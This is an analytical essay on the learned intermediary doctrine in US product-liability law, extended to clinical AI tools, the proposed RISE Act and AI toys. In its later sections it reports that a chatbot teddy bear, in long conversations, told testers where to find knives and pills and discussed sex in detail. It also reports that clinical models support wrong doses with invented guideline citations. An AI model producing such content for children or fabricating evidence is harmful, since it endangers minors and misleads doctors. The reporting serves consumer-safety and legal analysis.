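Wyeth was further removed from the clinic in *Reyes*. In 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave polio vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes. Anita contracted polio and lost the use of her legs. The nurse had read Wyeth's leaflet, but the clinic's nurses did not pass its warnings on to parents. Wyeth claimed it had not known that the clinic would dispense the vaccine without a doctor's judgement, but its own expert witness agreed that the industry knew most people got the vaccine at mass or county clinics. Judge Wisdom held that it was enough that Wyeth had reason to know, and upheld a verdict of $200,000. A manufacturer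 therefore cannot avoid this exception by staying away from the clinic and not asking how it works.

### Contraceptives that patients choose

Carole MacDonald was 26 when her gynaecologist prescribed Ortho's contraceptive pill in 1973. Almost three years later she had a stroke that destroyed about a fifth of her brain tissue. The pill dispenser carried a warning of "abnormal blood clotting which can be fatal", and a booklet mentioned clots in the brain, but neither used the word "stroke". MacDonald testified that she had read both and would not have taken the pill if she had known it could cause a stroke.

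The jury found that Ortho had adequately warned MacDonald's gynaecologist but not MacDonald herself. Under the usual rule Ortho would have won, and the trial judge ruled in its favour. Massachusetts's highest court reinstated the jury's verdict. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1985), Justice Abrams treated the learned intermediary doctrine as one application of a general test, which asks whether a manufacturer can reasonably rely on someone else to pass on its warning. She found that Ortho could not reasonably rely on the doctor here. A healthy woman choosing a contraceptive usually takes an active part in the decision and sees the doctor only about once a year. MacDonald had last seen hers eleven months before her stroke. Federal regulators had also found that users needed written information because they could not remember everything a doctor told them.

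Justice O'Connor, dissenting, objected that a doctor who prescribes the pill must still judge whether it suits the patient and explain the risks. On this view, printed warnings are a poor substitute because a patient may not know about the condition that puts her in danger. These are good arguments against calling the doctor passive, but they don't show that warning users directly was impractical. Ortho already gave users written warnings, so it could hardly say that the doctor was the only practical channel, and it could have added the word "stroke" at almost no cost.

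### Advertising to patients

Manufacturers began advertising prescription drugs directly to the public in the 1980s, and by 1998 they were spending $1.3 billion a year on it. Wyeth promoted Norplant, a contraceptive that a doctor implants under the skin of the arm, on television and in women's magazines. Women who sued in New Jersey alleged that the advertisements praised its convenience but did not mention the pain and scarring that could follow its removal.

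O'Hern, writing for the majority in *Perez*, thought such advertising undercut the usual assumptions. A company that can reach millions of people on television can't claim it has no way to reach patients. If it urges them to ask for a product by name, it also can't complain that a warning would intrude on their relationship with the doctor. The court held that manufacturers who advertise to patients must warn them too. It softened the rule by presuming that a warning was adequate if it met the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator. Unless the manufacturer had concealed something, compliance would be "virtually dispositive".

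The majority did not excuse doctors. O'Hern imagined a diabetic who asks an overworked doctor for an advertised drug that is especially dangerous to diabetics. If the doctor does not ask about diabetes, a jury could divide responsibility between the doctor and the manufacturer.

Justice Pollock, dissenting, argued that New Jersey's legislature had already written the doctrine into a statute in 1987. He also thought Norplant was a poor test case, because a doctor has to cut into the patient's arm to insert it and so plays an active part in the treatment. The majority conceded that Norplant was probably not the best example. A federal appeals court, applying Texas law to Norplant that year, had kept the doctrine wherever a doctor-patient relationship existed. The New Jersey majority's reasoning is most convincing for misleading advertisements, since a manufacturer that has misled patients should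 not be able to rely entirely on their doctors to correct the mistake.

### Rejecting the whole doctrine

West Virginia went much further in 2007. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Karl*, Nancy Gellner's doctor gave her samples of the drug Propulsid that representatives of its manufacturer, Janssen, had supplied. She died suddenly on the third day of taking it, and her estate sued both the doctor and Janssen. Janssen argued that it had met its duty by warning the doctor.

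In *State Ex Rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl* (2007), Chief Justice Davis declined to adopt the learned intermediary doctrine, citing the current state of the drug industry and doctor-patient relations. InsureReinsure's *West Virginia Rejects the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2007) reports that the court thought the doctrine outdated, partly because manufacturers now push their products onto the public. The decision gave drug manufacturers the same duty to warn consumers that makers of other products have, but did not make them liable for every injury.

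The vote was three to two, as Bexis (2007) noted on a blog critical of the ruling. Justice Maynard, concurring in *Karl* (2007), worried that if a heavily advertised drug injured someone, the doctrine would let the manufacturer out of the lawsuit and leave a small-town doctor to pay. Justice Starcher, also concurring in *Karl* (2007), thought the doctrine so full of "contradictions, caveats and exceptions" that courts could not apply it fairly. Justice Albright, dissenting in *Karl* (2007), called the majority "exceptionally shortsighted" for deciding that the doctrine had completely outlived its purpose.

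Maynard's point has some force, but the doctrine releases a manufacturer only if it adequately warned the doctor, who then had information the patient lacked. The exceptions are also less arbitrary than Starcher suggests, because each applies where at least one of the usual assumptions about doctors is doubtful. An article from the Federalist Society, a group of conservative and libertarian lawyers, adds that *Karl* did not involve advertising to consumers. West Virginia's legislature later reversed the decision by statute.

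The Texas Supreme Court took the opposite side in *Centocor, Inc. v. Hamilton* (2012), keeping the doctrine and refusing an exception for advertising. O'Connor had made the best argument for this position in *MacDonald*, which is that manufacturers are good at collecting data on thousands of patients, while doctors are good at explaining what the data mean for one of them. An advertisement may change what a patient asks for, but it does not give her the doctor's training or let her write the prescription.

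Most American courts agree that warning the doctor is usually enough. The Federalist Society article counted 39 states, plus the District of Columbia, whose own courts had adopted this doctrine, and eight more where federal judges had predicted that state courts would. InsureReinsure counted 22 states besides West Virginia whose highest courts had not adopted it, but that doesn't mean those courts had rejected it, since some may never have considered the question.

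### When the doctor would have prescribed anyway

A patient whose doctor wasn't adequately warned still has to show that an adequate warning would have prevented her injury. Doctors often testify that they would have prescribed the treatment anyway, and some courts reject the claim on that basis. In California, after *Himes*, that testimony no longer necessarily defeats the claim.

Michelle Himes had severe depression, and her doctors had tried at least nine drugs without success. Dr Raymond Fidaleo then gave her 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a brief current through the head to induce a seizure. Himes said that it left her with brain damage and permanent memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the device, had not warned Fidaleo of those risks. Fidaleo testified that he would have recommended the treatment even if he had known of them. A federal trial judge dismissed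 her claim for that reason, and the appeals court asked the California Supreme Court whether the claim should depend on what the doctor would have recommended.

The court unanimously answered that it was not. A patient in Himes's position can succeed by proving that:

1. the doctor would have passed the stronger warning on to her; and
2. an objectively prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, even though the doctor still recommended it.

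Groban reasoned that informed consent would be pointless if only the doctor's decision counted. The patient may refuse treatment, and the doctrine exists partly to help her make an informed choice. But her testimony that she would have refused is not conclusive, because by the time of the trial she knows what went wrong.

The doctor's advice still carries great weight under this test. A jury also considers how ill the patient was, how well established the treatment was, and what else she could have tried. Groban took an example from an earlier informed consent case, in which a paraplegic man depended on his arms to move about and physical therapy had improved his injured shoulder by about 20%. A jury could find that a prudent person in his position would have refused a riskier procedure on that shoulder. Himes may find it harder to show that a prudent patient would have refused, since Somatics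 described her treatment as a last resort to save her life. Groban accepted that prudent patients might rarely refuse such treatment, but left her case to the federal courts.

Boranian (2024), writing on the same blog as Bexis, welcomed the court's decision to leave the basic doctrine alone but warned that the new test would lead to "outright speculation". The criticism is partly fair. The older test already required a guess about what a doctor would have done with information the doctor never had, and *Himes* adds a guess about how an imaginary patient would have responded to that doctor's advice.

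Other courts have dealt with the uncertainty differently. In *Reyes*, where no doctor was involved, Wisdom presumed that Anita's parents would have acted on a warning unless Wyeth produced evidence that they would not have. In *Centocor*, the Texas court rejected the claim because no evidence showed that the patient or her doctors would have acted differently. Groban read the case as possible support for the California rule because the court had considered the patient's likely decision as well as the doctors'.

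### How often doctors pass warnings on

Warnings to doctors help patients only if the doctors act on them or pass them on. In *Perez*, O'Hern cited a newspaper report of a 1997 FDA survey in which only a third of 1,000 patients said that a doctor had told them about dangerous side effects of their medicines. But the survey is old and relied on patients' memories, and some may have forgotten a warning. Recordings of consultations would be better evidence of what doctors said.

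The lawsuits contain similar stories. MacDonald testified that her gynaecologist had told her only that the pill might cause bloating. Somatics's lawyer told the court in *Himes* that Fidaleo had never read any of the company's materials. But people sue when something has gone wrong, so we can't judge from these cases how common such failures are.

A doctor's silence also matters more with some drugs than with others. A doctor who knows that chloroquine can damage the eyes can look for early signs and stop the drug, even if the patient has never heard of the risk. With the contraceptive pill, the patient may be the only person who can spot the danger in time. Ortho's booklet told users to call a doctor immediately about weakness or numbness in an arm or leg. Ortho argued that MacDonald, who had read the booklet, did not tell her gynaecologist about two episodes of numbness in her hand. Direct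 warnings can fail too, which is a reason to warn both the doctor and the patient.

Under *Himes*, a doctor's habit of saying nothing may help a manufacturer that gave no warning, because the patient cannot use the new route to prove causation if the doctor would not have passed the warning on. Groban expressly left open what happens when the doctor was careless in reading or communicating warnings. In *Sterling*, the Eighth Circuit had refused to let a manufacturer that failed to warn use doctors' carelessness as a defense, and that seems the better answer.

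A manufacturer would probably keep the protection of the doctrine despite a finding like the FDA's. The test under section 6(d) is whether doctors are in a position to reduce the risk, and a doctor who has the warning and sees the patient is in that position even if she says nothing. By contrast, if a supplier of industrial materials knew that two-thirds of its buyers didn't pass its warnings on to users, a jury could easily find that the supplier should have warned the users directly.

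## AI used by doctors, and a bill that would leave liability with professionals

A prescription drug normally reaches a patient through a doctor, but AI advice about drugs can reach her with or without one. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, consider both cases. When software in the hospital's records system flags a dangerous combination of drugs or suggests a dose, the doctor decides what to do about it. In that case, Etkin and Joralemon think the learned intermediary doctrine may still protect the developer against a claim that it failed to warn the patient. When the patient asks a chatbot herself, there is no doctor to warn, so the developer owes its duty to the patient.

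Doctors still have some role on the second route, where patients consult chatbots themselves. Etkin and Joralemon argue that malpractice law may come to require doctors to ask about advice from chatbots, much as they already ask about herbal remedies. Patients may not volunteer this information. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 29% said that no patient had ever told them about using AI. A doctor could therefore be checking advice from chatbots that neither she nor her hospital chose. On the first route, she at least knows about the tool, but it is unclear whether she can do for a model what courts assume she does for a drug.

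### What a warning about a model tells a doctor

A doctor who reads that a contraceptive pill can cause blood clots can reduce the risk by asking whether the patient has ever had one. But if a developer warns her that its model sometimes invents clinical guidelines, she does not know which advice is false, so she can act on the warning only by checking every recommendation. That might take as long as making the decision without the model.

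A more specific warning would help the doctor more. If the developer warned her that in tests the model often missed dose reductions for elderly patients with weak kidneys, she could check those patients' doses more carefully. Whether a doctor can perform her usual role therefore depends partly on how much testing the developer has done.

Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, is pessimistic about two safeguards that courts tend to trust: the FDA's regulation of medical devices that use AI, and the doctor's expertise. Tschider finds that the FDA lacks expertise in AI and has moved towards less rigorous review. Judges may still defer to the FDA and the doctor, and so deny compensation to patients whom neither protected. Etkin and Joralemon cite the article for its doubt about whether a doctor can act as an intermediary for a system whose reasoning she cannot see.

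Opacity alone is a weak objection. Doctors prescribe acetaminophen even though scientists haven't settled how it relieves pain. They can do so because every tablet is the same and long experience has shown how often the drug causes harm, and to whom. But an AI model may give different answers to the same question, and its developer may replace it within months.

Unlike a drug, an AI model can supply an argument for its own recommendation. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, points out that a model can support a wrong dose with fluent reasoning and a citation to a guideline that does not exist. It can also cite a real source that does not support the claim, which the doctor will discover only by reading the source. If she asks the model for an explanation, she gets more text with the same weakness. Xu concludes that the developer is better placed than the doctor to detect such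 failures, which reverses the usual assumption about drugs.

The FDA also relies on the doctor. Under guidance it revised in January 2026, the agency does not regulate some decision-support software as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Xu doubts that a language model can meet this condition. If a court then excuses the developer because a doctor reviewed the advice, perhaps nobody will have examined whether such reviews work.

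The best reply is that a doctor can be useful without understanding the model. She can examine the patient, she often knows things that the record omits, and she can decline the advice. A wrong dose recommendation harms nobody until someone acts on it. Warning patients directly would also be a poor substitute, since a hospital patient can hardly check the hospital's software. But this reply depends on doctors usually noticing when the advice is wrong, and researchers have tested whether they do.

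### Experiments with wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

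*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who saw planted errors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given sound suggestions, on a scale covering both their reasoning and their answers. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors who saw planted errors put the right diagnosis first 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others.

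These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because the doctors who saw planted errors still received sound suggestions on three of the six cases. If they did as well as the other group on those three, they scored only about 62% on the rest. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. An experiment with 223 health professionals suggests that it is. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, correct advice greatly improved their simulated diagnoses, while wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were alone.

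Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, another small simulation in breast imaging, found that more training gave marked protection, but its researchers wanted larger studies to confirm this.

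Having the software explain its advice is not a reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more to answers that are hard to check.

None of these experiments involved real patients. A doctor at a bedside might take more care and could call a pharmacist, but she may also have less than the twelve and a half minutes per case that the doctors in Pakistan had. The radiologists also saw far more wrong suggestions than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. Rarer errors could well be harder to catch, because people have little reason to keep checking a tool that is nearly always right.

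The learned intermediary doctrine can still apply to AI despite these results, because courts ask whether doctors in general can reduce a risk, and even the doctors who received bad advice resisted some of it. But the results make it hard to treat a doctor's approval as a dependable safeguard. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, draws a similar conclusion from the growing research and finds doctors poorly prepared for the amount of oversight that regulators and hospitals leave to them.

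Hospitals may still be tempted to rely on that oversight. *Consent All the Way Down*, a commentary on Stanford Law School's website, criticises a 2025 proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* about when hospitals should tell patients that they use AI. The proposal would let a hospital use a tool without telling patients if human reviewers are likely enough to catch its errors, though it concedes that reviewers may be too busy or too trusting to catch them.

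### When the checker is less accurate than the AI

In the experiments with planted errors, doctors had to correct an adviser that was worse than they were. In other cases, the doctor may be the less accurate of the two. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models to reach a diagnosis. Microsoft AI titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

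An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how the test works. Researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that unfold step by step. The doctor or the AI chooses what to ask and which tests to order, a separate language model reveals the answers, and the participant decides when to commit to a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results in *Science*:

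| | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors worked alone, without the specialists they might have consulted in a hospital, and the test measured diagnoses rather than patient outcomes. Still, the gap is large enough to raise doubts about how much a doctor's review would add.

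Suppose a doctor reviews the system's answers to 100 of the complex cases, of which 83 are right and 17 are wrong. If she overrules one in ten of the right answers, she introduces about eight errors, and she must correct about half of the 17 wrong answers to make up for them. Judging an answer can be easier than finding it, so her own score of 36% does not prove that she would fail. But she would have to be very selective about when to disagree.

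In an older trial with a much weaker model, doctors failed to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with access had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. More recent work suggests that doctors may benefit more if they have training or work collaboratively with the model, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

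A doctor's review probably adds the most when she knows something the model doesn't, and much less when she only works through the same facts again. In Microsoft's test, the answers came from a written case file, but a real patient may forget to mention a medicine or understate how much they drink. A doctor can notice this and find out which risks the patient is willing to take.

It also matters whether doctors make their assessments before or after seeing the AI's. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. A doctor who commits to an assessment before seeing the AI's answer can't simply defer to it, but the hospital then pays for much of the work twice.

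Putting all the liability on the doctor could also make her overrule the AI too often. Malpractice law generally protects doctors who follow customary treatment. A doctor who departs from it on a model's advice and is wrong is more exposed to liability, so she has a reason to reject an unusual recommendation even when the model is more likely to be right. Etkin and Joralemon note that some legal scholars expect the opposite pressure eventually. They think that once AI tools are good enough, failing to consult one might count as malpractice.

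### Contracts that require a professional

Developers' usage policies often require human review. OpenAI's policies, revised in October 2025, prohibited using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's September 2025 policy was more specific. Businesses that used its model to advise consumers in fields such as healthcare and law had to have a qualified professional review the output before consumers received it, and had to disclose that they were using AI.

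These clauses resemble the duty to warn that the *Davis* court said Wyeth could have imposed on the medical society. They are also some evidence that the developer was actually relying on someone, which Special Electric could not show about its asbestos. But a clause does not make that reliance reasonable. "Involvement" could mean that a doctor once approved a template, and even a duty to review does not specify how carefully she must read.

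A developer that runs the model on its own computers can look for signs that a customer is ignoring the clause. Suppose a small clinic with two doctors sends 9,000 patient questions a day through the API. If each doctor worked ten hours without a break, she would have eight seconds per answer. The developer can't see what the clinic does with the replies, but it could do this arithmetic and ask the clinic for an explanation.

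A contract can also put liability on the developer. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, carries malpractice insurance for the system and assumes liability for injuries arising from it. Accepting liability gives a company a direct financial reason to find out how often its product is wrong.

### The RISE Act

US Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a very different arrangement on 12 June 2025. Her bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would make a developer immune from civil liability for its AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. It covers lawyers, engineers and financial advisers as well as doctors. In her office's press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*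 (2025), she argued that uncertain liability discourages investment and that professionals should remain responsible for the advice they give.

To qualify, a developer would have to publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date:

- **A model card**, which describes the sources of the training data, how the developer evaluated the product, how well it performed, its intended uses, its limitations and the safeguards against errors.
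- **A model specification**, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include the system prompt, any guiding principles that the developer used in training, and the guidance it gave to people who rated the model's answers. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

It would also have to give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes, and of the areas where its use is appropriate.

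The disclosure would be valuable even if few doctors read it, since hospitals and independent researchers could. But the word "known" weakens the documentation requirement. The ordinary duty to warn also covers dangers that a manufacturer should know about, which gives manufacturers a reason to test. Under the bill, a developer that had never tested its model on elderly patients would have no known failures among them to document. The model card only partly fixes this. It must describe the developer's evaluations at least as rigorously as other companies describe theirs, so the standard would be low if the whole industry tested little.

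A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. If it learned on 1 March that its model misses dose reductions, it would have until 31 March, so it would not lose its immunity under this rule for an injury on 20 March. If it still had not published the update when another patient was injured on 10 April, it would lose the immunity only if the missing update caused that injury. The bill does not require the developer to correct or withdraw the model, though a court that followed *Lance v. Wyeth* might.

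The immunity would cover ordinary carelessness, which most claims against a developer would allege, but not recklessness or wilful misconduct. Recklessness roughly means going ahead despite a serious risk that one knows about, so a developer that knew in March of a potentially fatal error and kept quiet might still be liable. The immunity also would not bar state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation, or claims about use outside professional work, such as those of a patient who asked a chatbot directly.

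The bill's definition of "developer" covers the company that trained the model and anyone who modifies an AI product or offers one under their own brand, so it would include many deployers. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records could argue that it was a developer and claim the immunity, although it might still have to pay for the malpractice of doctors it employs. This would give a lot of protection to institutions that may know little about the risks. *Consent All the Way Down* cites a 2025 survey in which only 8% of healthcare organisations were "very confident" that they could identify emerging AI risks.

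Under California's asbestos test, a supplier has to show much more about the party it relied on.

| | California's test for industrial suppliers | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The supplier warned the buyer of the specific hazard, or knew that the buyer was or should have been aware of it. | The developer published the two documents and told professionals about known limitations and failure modes. |
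| Reliance | The supplier must prove that it actually relied on the buyer to warn users, and that this was reasonable. | The developer need not prove that it relied on the professional. |
| Signs that the other party is careless | They count against the supplier. | They matter only if they make the developer reckless, or if the professional's carelessness takes the case outside the bill's definitions. |
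| Claims affected | Failure to warn. | All civil claims over the product's errors, including claims about its design. |

The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day Lummis introduced it, and it does not appear to have advanced since. Its planned starting date, 1 December 2025, has passed. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

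More recent proposals would increase developers' obligations. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a duty of care for AI companies, though their draft would also override state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

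### A wrong dose, approved without reading

Xu describes an invented case that shows how much turns on these rules. An 82-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat needs apixaban, which prevents clots but can cause bleeding. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. The prescribing information halves it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions:

1. They are 80 or older.
2. They weigh 60 kg or less.
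3. Their blood creatinine, a measure of how well the kidneys work, is 1.5 mg/dL or more.

This patient weighs 58 kg, has a creatinine level of 1.7, and so meets all three. The hospital's model recommends the full dose anyway and supports it with invented guideline language. In Xu's version, the doctor is short of time, finds the explanation convincing and approves the dose. Suppose instead that she clicks "approve" without reading anything. The patient has a severe haemorrhage and needs intensive care.

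The doctor is very likely liable for malpractice, since a reasonably careful doctor would have checked the three conditions. A claim that the developer should have given a better warning would probably fail even if its warnings were poor, because a doctor who did not read the recommendation is unlikely to have read a warning beside it.

Xu's proposal would not help this patient much either. It would move part of the liability to the developer when a model produces a harmful error, supports it with fabricated evidence, and the doctor has no feasible way to check. Those conditions fit Xu's version of the case, but in this one the fake guideline didn't deceive anyone.

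The patient's best claim against the developer is that the software's design was defective. A few lines of conventional software could compare her age, weight and creatinine with the three thresholds and stop the order. The approval screen could also show those numbers beside the dose. The developer or the hospital would have to make these changes only once, while doctors have to remember the rule for every patient. The learned intermediary doctrine concerns warnings, so the doctor's role would not by itself defeat this claim, but the patient would still have to persuade the court to treat the software as a product.

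The RISE Act would eliminate the design claim if the developer had published its documents and was not reckless. Suppose a jury puts the damages at $1 million and would have held the developer 40% responsible. The bill does not specify whether the doctor must pay that $400,000 or the patient must go without it.

The developer's immunity might depend on one phrase. The bill defines a learned professional as someone who has specialised training, holds a licence, owes clients a duty of care, and "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". This doctor exercised no judgement. A court could read the phrase as a description of how her profession works, which would mean she qualifies and the developer is immune. It could instead consider what she did in this case, which would mean she does not qualify and the patient can sue the developer.

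The first reading fits the rest of the definition, which mostly describes a person's standing. Under the second, the phrase adds a requirement, since almost anyone with a licence and a duty of care is already supposed to exercise judgement. The second reading would also give developers a reason to design products that doctors actually read. But it would make immunity uncertain in just the cases where a developer would want it, because each lawsuit could become a dispute about how closely the doctor had looked. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful oversight requires a person with real competence and independence, not just a human's formal presence. If Congress agrees, it should write the second reading into the bill.

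A court that borrowed the asbestos test would ask the developer to prove that it had good reason to trust doctors to catch errors. The court would have to adapt the test slightly, because the developer isn't relying on doctors to pass on a warning. The ski bindings case is a loose precedent, since Salomon relied on the rental shop to treat boots as well as to warn skiers.

Suppose the software's logs record 1,000 recommended doses, 700 of which doctors approved within three seconds. A developer that had seen those logs could hardly claim that it was reasonable to rely on the doctors. A developer that had never asked the hospital for the logs would not be much better off, because the test takes account of what a reasonable supplier would have known.

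The acceptance rate alone is weaker evidence. In another of Xu's invented cases, doctors accept 99% of a chatbot's assessments that patients are at low risk of suicide, and Xu would consider treating such a system as one that works without human review. But if 99% of the assessments are right, careful doctors should accept about that many. Measuring how often doctors reject wrong advice would be more informative. A hospital could occasionally insert a recommendation it knows is wrong, block the order from reaching a patient, and count how many doctors notice. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. A developer that asked for these results, and acted when they were poor, would have much better grounds for relying on doctors than one that had only published a model card.

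## A talking teddy bear: when a model developer relies on a toymaker

When a toy company builds a chatbot into a teddy bear, no professional reviews its answers before a child hears them. The model's developer designed it for adults and relies on the toymaker to make it suitable for children. In November 2025 a consumer group, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, published tests of a bear whose maker had failed to do this.

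The bear, Kumma, costs $99 and ships from China, where its maker, FoloToy, sells several AI toys. A child holds down a button in its paw to speak. The toy sends the child's words over the internet to a language model and reads the reply aloud. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another one on a website.

### What the testers heard

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes PIRG's tests of AI toys that cost less than $200 each. PIRG bought four, but one could not stay connected to the internet long enough to test. Researchers asked the other three a list of questions, both at the start of a conversation and later in conversations that lasted from ten minutes to an hour. They asked where to find dangerous objects and brought up sex, drugs and violence. They also said they had to leave, to see whether the toys would try to keep them talking, and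 checked privacy and parental controls.

When running on GPT-4o, Kumma told the user where they might find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. When the testers selected a different model, Mistral Large, the bear gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. In short exchanges about sex or drugs, it tended to offer a little information and change the subject. In longer conversations on GPT-4o, including one that started with the children's cartoon *Peppa Pig*, it discussed sexual practices in growing detail and introduced some that the tester had not mentioned.

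The other two toys did better. Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to xAI's Grok model, kept refusing certain topics even in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot, usually kept nothing from one question to the next, so its conversations could not stray far. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its rocket probably used an OpenAI model too. If so, much of the difference between the rocket and the bear came from the toymaker's own work.

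PIRG's testers were adults, and the group conceded that a child was unlikely to ask about sex the way they did. The toys also gave different answers to the same question at different times, and PIRG presented its results as a sample. Although the tests show only what Kumma could say, not how often a child would hear it, a toymaker could have run the same tests in an afternoon.

### Suspended, and back within two weeks

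PIRG's report came out on 13 November. The next day the group announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma. It then stopped selling all its toys and told PIRG it was carrying out a company-wide safety audit, according to the technology news site Futurism.

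Kumma was back on sale less than two weeks later. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* explains that the company tightened its rules on topics and enforced them in its own cloud software, where users can't change them. The changes seem to have worked. PIRG retested the bear in December and found it "better behaved". Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in PIRG's tests a year later, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats.

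It is less clear which model the bear was using by then. In *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*, Landymore reported in December 2025 that it ran on OpenAI's newer GPT-5 models, and inferred that the audit had satisfied OpenAI. But in March 2026, when FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, OpenAI told PIRG that it had not restored the company's access. FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. FoloToy says its toys do not rely on any single provider by default.

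In a lawsuit, an injured child's family would have to prove which company's model produced the answer, and that would be harder if the toy let its owner switch models.

### One rule for children, another for companies that sell to them

For its March 2026 follow-up, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, PIRG tried to sign up for developer access at five AI companies. In *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted little more than contact and payment details. Anthropic alone asked what the testers wanted its models for and whether they were making a product for minors.

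PIRG then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* names the three as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's questions did not keep the testers out. Because the bear was only a simulation, the exercise tested the checks at sign-up but not later monitoring. A developer might have noticed a real product once thousands of children were using it.

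OpenAI replied that every company using its API must follow its policies protecting minors, that it acts against companies it finds breaking them, and that it runs classifiers (programs that sort text automatically) to help detect harm to minors. Anthropic told NBC News that companies building on its models must use safeguards suited to their users' ages. Google and xAI did not answer NBC's request for comment.

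The developers' terms for children who use a chatbot directly were quite different from their terms for companies that build products for children, according to reports by PIRG and NBC News between November 2025 and March 2026.

| Developer | People using its own chatbot | Companies using its API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Must be 13 or over, with a parent's consent until 18 | May make products for children, but must "keep minors safe" and not expose them to content such as graphic violence or sex |
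| Anthropic | Must be 18 or over | May serve minors if they add age-appropriate safeguards and tell users that the product uses AI |
| Google | Must be 13 or over | May not use its models in services directed at under-18s or likely to attract them |
| xAI | Must be 13 or over | Face no matching age rule in the business terms |

The detailed rules do not always reach the people who need them. NBC News found that Anthropic did not show its extra guidelines on serving minors to customers who signed up as individuals rather than organisations.

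Anthropic also describes this division of labour in its constitution, the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. Operators (companies and individuals who build on Claude) take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms when they accept Anthropic's usage policies. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may still end up talking to minors through other companies' products and wants it to use sensible judgement when that happens, so the toymaker is left with only part of the job.

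R.J. Cross, who worked on both PIRG studies, told Futurism that it makes no sense for companies without a child-safe chatbot of their own to let anyone with a credit card build one. The lack of a child-safe chatbot is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a toymaker can confine a model to stories and games, which the developer of a general chatbot can't do without ruining it for adults. Curio's rocket and the repaired Kumma suggest that an adult model can become a much safer toy. The objection to letting anyone with a credit card build one is harder to answer, because the developer doesn't know whether a given customer will make the model safer for children.

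### Sand, flint or asbestos

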